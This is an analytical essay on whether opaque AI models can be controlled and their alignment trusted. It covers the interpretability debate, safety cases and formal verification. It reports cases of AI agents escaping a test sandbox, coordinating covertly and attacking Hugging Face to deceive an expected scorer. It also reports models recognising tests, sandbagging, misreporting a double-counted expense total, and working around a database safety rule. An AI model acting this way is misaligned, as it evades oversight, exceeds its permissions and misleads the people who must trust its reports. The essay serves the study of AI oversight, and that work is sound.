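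The second premise is sound. Several goals can produce the same polite answers, just as several methods of addition give the same sums. But it doesn't establish how often training will produce a bad goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants and produced people who use contraception. This is a real case of a process selecting for one thing and producing creatures that want another, but it is only one case, and natural selection is quite unlike training.

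Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. If a decision depends on a billion weights, for example, any explanation short enough to follow has to leave some of them out. He has since argued that people could never fully control a superintelligent machine.

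He is probably right about complete explanations, but controlling a system seldom requires a complete explanation of it. The person controlling it needs answers to particular questions, such as whether it will ever do some specific harm. For example, the proof that the bank's neuron refuses everyone with a low income and a large debt holds even if nobody knows what the neuron is for.

Most of those questions are unanswerable for a language model too, which supports a weaker conclusion. Amodei writes that because nobody understands the internal mechanisms, developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and "struggle to rule [it] out". People may still be able to notice and correct a failure that nobody could rule out. How worrying this is depends on how bad the failure could be and how quickly it would happen.

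### Two meanings of "white box"

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI should be easier to control than people, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they can only set an example and hand out rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, and can calculate which changes would make a desired answer more likely. They also control everything the network reads, and can restart it from the same state to repeat an experiment. Belrose and Pope therefore call brains black boxes and networks white boxes, and reason that if crude methods usually work on people, precise ones should work better on AI.

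In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes replied by asking everyone to stop using both terms, because their meaning varies between fields. He offered two statements that he hoped all sides could accept. The first is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain fairly soon why it tends to tilt left in thin air. The second is that developers can view and adjust every number in a language model, which nobody can do even for a mouse's brain.

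| | Brain | Language model | Linux (an operating system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read and change every part? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they usually explain an output from those parts? | No | No | Yes |

A language model is a white box by the definition in the first row and a black box by the definition in the second. Belrose and Pope were using the first definition. Pope has since said that their point had almost nothing to do with interpretability and would hold even if the person running the training had no idea how the network works.

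They are right that access is useful without comprehension. Training changes each weight by a rule like this:

new weight = old weight − step × (change in loss ÷ change in weight)

A computer can apply the rule to a billion weights even though nobody knows what any of them means. The rule corrected the bank neuron's mistake about one customer in this way. But the loss is the only part of the rule that represents what people want, so changing the weights precisely doesn't help if the loss measures the wrong thing.

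Belrose and Pope think this kind of training would also remove hidden plots. They argue that training would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill someone, because the parts of the network used for plotting could be put to better use. The modular addition network offers some support for this, since training removed its memorised answers once it had a better method. However, that took thousands of extra passes through the data, and the memorised answers had only drawbacks by then. If unwanted machinery raised the score, training would tend to preserve it.

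In a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of training tasks have no legitimate solution. An agent that always follows its instructions can score at most 90%, while one that breaks them on the impossible tasks and receives credit a fifth of the time can score 92%. Training will then strengthen the rule-breaking with the precision that Belrose and Pope describe.

Byrnes also expects powerful future AI to work more like a brain and to keep changing its own weights as it thinks, so the results of an experiment on such a system would be out of date as soon as it learned anything new. Belrose said that their case does not depend on language models and covers any AI that developers align by optimising its weights directly. Byrnes also pointed out that an easy method of control helps only if people use it. He said some people will build AI that single-mindedly pursues a result because they badly want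 that result, and others will do it to see what happens. He was pessimistic about the future even assuming that the technical problem has an easy solution.

### Steering without understanding

People manage many things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Shepherds trained dogs for thousands of years without knowing about neurons. In each case people tried something, looked at the result and adjusted. Developers can test a model on far more cases than any drug company could afford, so perhaps they don't need an explanation either. Belrose and Pope say that raising children and training pets seem much harder than training a friendly AI.

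Mikhail Samin, in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that evolution also had "white-box" access to the human design while it optimised people for reproduction. This uses the term loosely, since evolution changes genes and the brain forms most of its connections later, whereas training sets a model's connections directly. But the example shows that access to a design doesn't guarantee that the result will have the intended goals.

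The comparison with medicines works well for many uses of AI. If a model sorts customers' emails and a test on 10,000 emails finds few mistakes, the company can reasonably use it without knowing how it works inside. The comparison is weaker when a system can recognise that people are testing it, because it may behave differently during the test. An aspirin tablet acts the same way in a clinical trial as it does at home. Amodei says that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. How he answers can be informative, but the method is clearly not reliable.

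Models show some awareness of their situation. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls this a symptom of something extremely complex inside the system that people can neither fully explain nor predict. He adds that his worry doesn't depend on whether the systems are truly self-aware. That seems right, because a test is affected only by whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

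Drug regulators also have time to respond, because harm usually appears in some patients first and a company can then withdraw the drug. But thousands of copies of an AI model can act at once and share what they have found, as happened in the summer of 2026.

### The agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, meaning each copy worked through a long task by itself using software tools. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Some of the agents escaped the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

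*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposedly cut off from the rest. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Nearly all of these were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

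In each task, an agent received a program with a known flaw and instructions to break in by exploiting that flaw alone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours the agents had worked out answers that would have passed. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had never installed such a check. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that check worked.

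Unlike an aspirin tablet, the agents therefore acted on a theory about their testers, although the theory was wrong. They also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but took part anyway. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% soon joined it.

Some evidence suggests that opaque models can still be controlled. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Developers can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without being able to read the model. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the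 dangerous actions.

Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough with so many agents. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of breaking out. (This figure is also invented, and so is the assumption that their chances are independent.) On average, 20 will succeed. If a safeguard reduces each agent's chance to 0.001%, the chance that at least one gets out is still

1 − 0.99999<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 0.18

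or about 18%, and one that gets out can help the others.

People did regain control, but late. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and the next day connected it with the attack. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to one company's mistakes.

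### Would readable internals have prevented the attack?

Most of the causes that OpenAI identified were things that people could have discovered, or already knew, without reading a single weight:

| What contributed | How people found out |
|---|---|
| Many tasks were probably impossible | Comparing results over many attempts |
| Training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their task | Reviewing the agents' written reasoning afterwards |
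| OpenAI had switched off safeguards | The company had chosen to |
| Early warnings did not stop the tests | Records of the alerts and the response |
| The isolation depended on faulty software | Ordinary security investigations |

The second row matters most for the dispute with Belrose and Pope. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over training runs that led to the research model. The company had complete access to the weights throughout, but its training process used that access to reinforce unwanted behaviour because it scored higher.

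The warnings began in late May, well before the attack, when one of OpenAI's teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the company took a compromised system offline and made repairs, but the people leading the response didn't realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the main attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

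The failure of the isolation counts against the view that hand-written code would solve the problem of control. The software meant to contain the agents was an ordinary program with readable source code. Like OpenSSL, it had faults that its developers did not know about, and the opaque agents found some of them.

The agents' reasoning was also readable, because they wrote it in English. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. The company believes that if its current system for monitoring such reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

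Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* (2026) casts doubt on whether this kind of monitoring is a reliable defence, partly because of the problems investigators had in reviewing the agents' transcripts. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Even if each contained only a million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need over 40 years of full-time work to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies missed data, reported differences that did not exist and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some had deliberately misled them.

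A readable system can still be too large for anyone to read, like the million lines of Bun. Better access to the networks' internals would have given the investigators even more to read. A detector that takes little compute, such as a linear probe for when a model recognizes that an action is forbidden, might have picked out the conversations that most needed attention. But in June people had already investigated an alarm, traced it to the test and let the test continue.

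Readable internals might have helped more before the test, by showing researchers what the model would do when it faced an impossible task and met other agents. No existing tool can do that reliably. Readable internals might also have shown what in training caused the behaviour. OpenAI has shown that cheating increased during training and that training sometimes rewarded it, which makes a causal link likely. A proper test would be to train the same model again without the faulty tasks and compare the two. METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent researchers to investigate such questions after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* (2026). The scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

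Better security would not remove the tendency either. The researchers told Axios that improved controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Yudkowsky thought people could learn from gradually larger disasters. The attack may be an early example, and OpenAI did tighten its controls afterwards. But one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

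### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei accepts that people need to understand powerful AI and argues that they can do so in time. He thinks many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. For example, developers find new tricks for getting past a model's safety training only by chance, but if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically. He also considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful and autonomous systems work.

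His forecast implies a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By those dates, the MRI would come at least three years too late.

To close the gap, Amodei suggests that more researchers work on interpretability, that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, and that the United States restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If the restrictions gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before developing AI further. That time would not cover even the shortest estimate of the gap, and it would be available only if the leading companies were willing to slow down. Amodei argues that partial progress would still help, because each advance in interpretability makes problems easier to find. His goal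 for 2027, detecting most problems, is also less ambitious than a full scan.

As evidence that interpretability tools are useful, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of the tools. This is encouraging, but the flaw was planted deliberately, and the teams knew there was something to find.

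Soares also objects that people who understand how networks work will see how to make them more capable. He expects them to learn this before they learn how to align the networks. If so, interpretability could speed up the growth in capability that Amodei hopes it will overtake. It is hard to tell how serious this risk is. Nothing in the research on large models so far suggests a dramatic gain in capability from interpretability, but a company that found one might not publish it.

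The Hugging Face attack weakens one of Amodei's premises and strengthens another. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real situations, because researchers couldn't catch models "red-handed" thinking such thoughts. A year later, investigators read agents' explicit plans to deceive a scorer, in the course of an attack on a real company. They needed no scan for this, only the agents' own words. (In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to automatic scorers.)

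Models' written reasoning may not remain a reliable source of evidence. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on this reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents did not try to disguise it, although they tried to falsify the records of their actions. If a developer began to reward reasoning that looked innocent, a model could learn to write innocent reasoning and behave as before. Researchers would then have to look inside the network, which is the best argument for Amodei's programme.

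### Building only what people can prove safe

Some researchers would rather not depend on understanding networks at all. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who wrote about AI's basic drives in 2008, propose an alternative in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that a sufficiently capable AI could find any weakness that testing had missed, so only a mathematical proof can give people lasting control. Since a simple program can check even a very long proof, as with the seL4 operating system kernel, people could let an AI they don't trust write the proof, and build computers that run only code with a valid proof. They also hope that AI tools will extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

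*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is correct.

A small example shows how this can work with a network that nobody understands. Suppose a network decides how much water to add to a tank that holds 100 litres:

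```
water = network(readings)            # nobody can explain this part
water = min(water, 100 - level)      # never add more than there is room for
level = level + water
```

The world model is the last line, which describes what adding water does. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. If the level is at most 100 to begin with, the second line ensures that the new level is at most

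level + (100 − level) = 100

so the tank can never overflow, whatever the network does. But if it rains and five litres fall into a full tank, the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, because it was about a tank without rain.

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof about symbols holds in the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world accurately. Proving that an AI will never help make a dangerous virus would require a mathematical model of how viruses affect the human body, in far more detail than biologists can supply. People would also have to keep inspecting the real machines to make sure they still matched the description. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help with the dangers that worry people most.

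Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact. It can include a range of possible rainfall, for instance, and the second line can leave room for the worst case, much as engineers add a safety margin to a bridge. This works if someone knows roughly how bad the worst case could be, which is plausible for rain but much less so for the effects of everything a language model might say to millions of people.

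Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for this approach in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. But no developer has a proof of this kind for a general-purpose language model. The networks in the 2026 verification competition were far smaller than these models, and nobody has written a specification for honesty that a verifier could use.

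Proofs look more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself. The isolated environment in OpenAI's test had to let certain messages through and block the rest, a job that people can define precisely. The seL4 team has already proved similar properties for its kernel. A verified barrier might have stopped agents whose workings no one could understand, if the rules, the hardware and the surrounding systems were also correct. It would not have fixed the impossible tasks or changed what training had rewarded, and someone would still have had to decide what to do about the alarm on 27 June.

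## How far can a claim of alignment be trusted when nobody can read the model?

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose language model is aligned, so developers have to infer it, mostly from how the model behaves in tests. How much they can infer depends on how closely the tests resemble real use, and on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### What a clean record shows

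Suppose developers run 3,000 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

and a higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it takes about three million clean trials to show that a rate is below one in a million. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million conversations a day.

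The calculation covers only situations like those tested. If developers pick their trials at random from ordinary requests, they learn nothing about how the model reacts to an impossible task, which many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had probably faced. The trials also have to be independent, and asking one question 3,000 times is closer to running one trial than 3,000.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July, describes a real audit of about this size. In each of about 3,200 sessions, an investigator model tried to provoke misbehaviour in a simulated scenario. A second model then scored the transcript on several dozen scales, such as deceiving the user or helping with fraud. Even if the model had never misbehaved, the simple calculation would not apply, because the sessions came from about 1,600 scenario descriptions,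 each used twice, and Anthropic chose the scenarios to cover unusual and difficult cases, not to match everyday use. Anthropic warns that the scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models. The investigator and scoring models were also Claude models, so they may share some of the blind spots of the model they were checking.

The audit therefore supports the claim that Opus 5 behaves better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in these scenarios, but it does not provide a failure rate for real use. The closest figure comes from monitoring Anthropic's own use of the model for real work. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses involved an attempt to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, though this includes only attempts that the monitor detected. In one case, an early version that had lost its login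 to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

Testers also need a measurable stand-in for the property they care about. In one honesty test, MASK, they first ask a model what it believes and then check whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. They don't have to define which activations count as a belief, but they do have to assume that the first answer was sincere. Opus 5 lied slightly more often on this test than two of Anthropic's other recent models and less often than the rest.

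### What a pass is worth

The value of a passed test depends on how easily a flawed model could pass it. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden flaw. Before any test, the probability that a given model is flawed, called the prior, is 10%. (The figures are invented, and the example assumes that sound models always pass.)

| | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Flawed share of those that pass |
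|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models pass 10% of the time | 10 | 900 | 10 ÷ 910 ≈ 1.1% |
| Flawed models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time | 90 | 900 | 90 ÷ 990 ≈ 9.1% |

In the first case, a pass is good evidence that a model is sound, but in the second it barely changes how likely the model is to be sound. Developers who see only the pass can't tell which case they are in, and nobody knows the right prior for a real model.

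A failure is much more informative. In this example only flawed models fail, so a single failure shows that the model is flawed. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing how the model worked.

### Models that recognise a test

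Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

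The simplest measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested is how often it mentions the possibility in its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used this measure when it tested whether a pre-release version of Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. The researchers made the scenarios unusually realistic, and in the main test Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time.

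The researchers then asked Opus 5 directly to tell records of real use from artificial copies of them. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and 50% for guessing. This measures what the model can do when asked, and it may not consider the question otherwise. So the share of tests that Opus 5 recognised without saying so is unknown, and could be small or very large.

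In another test, the researchers gave each model a transcript in which it had already begun to sabotage the research, and let it carry on. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 attempts (about 0.1%). Mythos 5 did so in 13.6%, although it could tell real records from copies 88% of the time. A model that can recognise a test therefore doesn't automatically behave well in it, which makes it less likely that models score well only because they know they are being tested. The institute still wrote that it could not be confident that Opus 5's results represented its behaviour in real use, because the model might notice a test and change its behaviour without saying so.

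Researchers can check whether such recognition affects a model's behaviour by suppressing it. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had found activations linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more in some of the tests. At least some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested, although changing activations can also disturb a model in other ways.

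Anthropic found a clear example of silent awareness in an early version of Opus 5 by using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. The model was auditing expenses, and its instructions didn't mention a grader. One receipt broke two overlapping rules, so charging for both would count the overlap twice. In its written reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and point out the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions of the same moment included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

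Someone who read only the written reasoning would have expected the note. Such descriptions often contain false details, but these matched what the model did next better than its stated plan did.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. For Opus 5, Anthropic connected the model to real, isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code. It also used 163 scenarios that began with records of real sessions in which the model had a particularly good opportunity to undermine the company. Anthropic judges it unlikely that the model's awareness of being tested significantly weakened its overall conclusions, which may be right, but the company did not measure this.

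There is also a limit to how realistic tests can be. To find out whether a model would sabotage important research, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. The UK institute notes that its tests necessarily involve higher stakes than ordinary use, which probably helps models distinguish the two. Developers can avoid this problem by monitoring real use, but then they discover a serious failure only when it happens.

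### What auditors gain by looking inside

In principle, an auditor who can examine activations doesn't have to rely on the model's good behaviour. To test how well this works, researchers need models with known flaws, so they use auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams look for it.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025, and several teams found the planted flaw. Amodei describes it as practical experience and says the methods still have to be scaled up.

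Auditing games could help estimate how often a flawed model passes an audit, which is the most important number in the table of 1,000 models. If auditors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws, a clean audit deserves about as much trust as the table's first row indicates. A single game with one planted flaw can't establish this rate. Even many games would measure only how well auditors find the kinds of flaw that researchers think to plant.

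*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later studied a harder problem. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team trained some models to sandbag, and a second team tried to distinguish them from models that did not, but could not do so reliably. Some of the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that their outputs too rarely gave them away. Examining the models' internals was more promising but produced false alarms. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging.

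Developers' routine checks are less thorough than this. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 transcripts of Opus 5 taking tests of dangerous abilities. An automated grader flagged 18 as possibly suspicious. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to score extra points but decided not to use it because it thought this would be cheating. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. But the company read only what the model wrote, and a model that imitated a weaker one well could have produced much the same transcripts.

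Anthropic did examine Opus 5's activations in other cases. A Claude-based investigator used the autoencoder to compare them with the model's stated reasoning, mainly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. This makes the method better suited to explaining known misbehaviour than to finding unsuspected misbehaviour.

Even so, an explanation can be useful. In one transcript, a security rule stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model wrote that it could either use a workaround or leave the job to the user, and then used the workaround. The autoencoder's description of the moment just before it did so suggested that the model assumed it had the user's approval, although nobody had given it. Knowingly ignoring a rule and wrongly assuming permission look the same from outside, but they need different corrections.

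Better tools will not reveal every flaw in a model. Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a hidden flaw that no practical test will find.

### From "very low" to "low"

Developers seldom claim outright that a model is aligned. In July 2026, Anthropic rated Opus 5's overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". This risk is the chance that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models will play a large part in causing significant harm. A model with bad goals could receive the same rating if it had little ability or opportunity to act on them.

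Anthropic based the rating largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall, that its behaviour in tests is no more worrying, and that its ability to act covertly does not reduce confidence in the assessment. The rating of Fable 5 relied in turn on an earlier report about Mythos Preview. Relying on earlier assessments saves work when models are similar, but any mistake in them may carry over to later ones.

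Researchers measure covert ability with SHADE-Arena, a test in which they tell a model to carry out a harmful task alongside a legitimate one without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4 to 5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. In LinuxArena, a similar test in realistic software systems, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. Anthropic states that if a model became too good at these tests, the company could no longer trust its current behavioural evidence about alignment.

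So part of the case for trusting Opus 5 is that it isn't yet good enough at deceiving its overseers. This argument is reasonable today, but it will tend to weaken as AI improves. That improvement hasn't been steady so far, since the earlier model Mythos Preview did better than Opus 5 on both tests. The argument also depends on the model trying its hardest when researchers ask it to be stealthy.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company said it had become less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model had the best scores of any so far on the automated audit.

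The scores had therefore improved while the rating got worse, which is consistent if the incidents reduced Anthropic's confidence in what such scores can show. The company also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. These should make it harder for a model to fail in the same ways unnoticed, but Anthropic added them only after such failures had occurred.

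Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the fuller argument behind the rating. It consists of eight claims, which include these:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Severe misalignment that is present in all situations and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
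| If such misalignment exists, something will prevent or limit a catastrophe | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic bases the third judgement on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the nature of the training it actually used, and its alignment assessment. It calls hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

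Several modest reasons to trust a model may not add up to a strong one if they could all be wrong for the same reason. In the earlier example of 100 flawed models among 1,000, suppose that each of two checks misses 10 of the flawed models. If the checks miss flaws independently, only about one flawed model passes both, and a model that passes both has a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If both checks miss the same 10 models, that chance is 1.1%, the same as with one check.

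Evaluation awareness could distort several checks at once. It could make the current model look better in the assessment than it is, and it could have done the same for the earlier models whose good record counts in the current model's favour. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, and that relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

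### Safety cases and aircraft software

Anthropic sets out its claims one by one, so a critic can attack a particular step. Engineers in other industries call this kind of structured argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and compares how safety cases are used for AI with how safety-critical industries use them.

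*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as part of development. OpenAI addressed training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. A safety case for training is harder to make in one respect, because nobody can test the finished model before training starts. The argument has to rely on earlier models and on the safeguards around the training.

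Aircraft software shows how much such an argument normally gains from readable code. Aviation authorities expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need

3 ÷ (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 3,000,000,000

hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Nobody can do this for hand-written software either. Authorities therefore also look at how people built the program. For the most critical software, engineers have to connect every requirement to the code that carries it out, and explain any code that serves no requirement. They also have to show that their tests have exercised every decision in the program.

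Developers of language models can't supply this evidence. They can write down a requirement, such as "do not deceive the user", but they can't point to the weights that implement it or identify the ones that serve no requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much. A single prompt can run nearly every line of the code that operates a model, because differences between answers come from the numbers that the code processes. No one has a proof for a language model like the one for seL4, either.

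When nobody can read a model, developers have to rely on testing, monitoring and arguments that safeguards will limit the damage if it misbehaves. The safeguards are often ordinary software, so engineers can examine some of them as they would any other program. This gives developers a good reason to build their safety cases around containment, even though containment also failed in 2026. Claims about a general-purpose model are also harder to support because people use it for almost anything, whereas a flight control program has a fixed set of inputs and one aircraft to fly.

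Safety-critical industries also usually have someone other than the manufacturer examine the argument. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Opus 5 itself, although it gave the UK institute early access and printed the institute's criticisms in full. METR and another outside organisation, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release. Outside testers are less likely to favour the company, but they can't read the weights any better than the company can.

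### Evidence of danger is weak too

People often see opacity as a reason for alarm, but Amodei points out that it also makes it hard to find definitive evidence of large-scale risks, and therefore to win support for dealing with them. In 2025 he thought the arguments that training might produce deceit or a desire for power were mostly vague and theoretical. Some people found them completely convincing and others found them laughable, and he sympathised with both.

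Models had already lied or deceived in many experiments, but researchers had often guided the training somewhat artificially. A sceptic can reply that a model may misbehave in a contrived scenario because the scenario is contrived, much as a person might behave badly in a game.

The table of 1,000 models can be adapted to show how much this matters. Suppose that 90 of the 100 flawed models misbehave in such a scenario, but so do 30% of the 900 sound ones, which is 270. The chance that a misbehaving model is flawed is then

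90 ÷ (90 + 270) = 25%

which is higher than the original 10% but far from conclusive. If a more realistic scenario provoked only 1% of the sound models, or 9 of them, the chance would be 90 ÷ 99, or about 91%. (These figures are invented too.) Artificial tests therefore weaken both kinds of evidence. A pass is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test, and a failure is less alarming if a sound model might also have failed.

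Examining a model's activations doesn't always show whether it is aligned, because the same activations can fit more than one reading. When Opus 5 could leave notes for its own later sessions, the autoencoder's descriptions associated this with "self-preservation". Someone who accepts Omohundro's argument about basic drives might see the association as an early sign of such a drive. Anthropic did not find the behaviour concerning in itself, because the phrase served as a label for the notes and did not express a wish to survive.

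Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 was aware of breaking the rules while it took some reckless or destructive actions. The model may have known it should stop and gone ahead anyway, or the network may have represented the action as forbidden without that affecting its choice. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model acted differently.

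The lack of proof that a model is dangerous is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, unless researchers had a good chance of finding such proof. When the evidence is weak on both sides, much depends on who has to make the case. The manufacturer of a new airliner has to show that it is safe, so aviation authorities can keep it on the ground without showing that it is dangerous.
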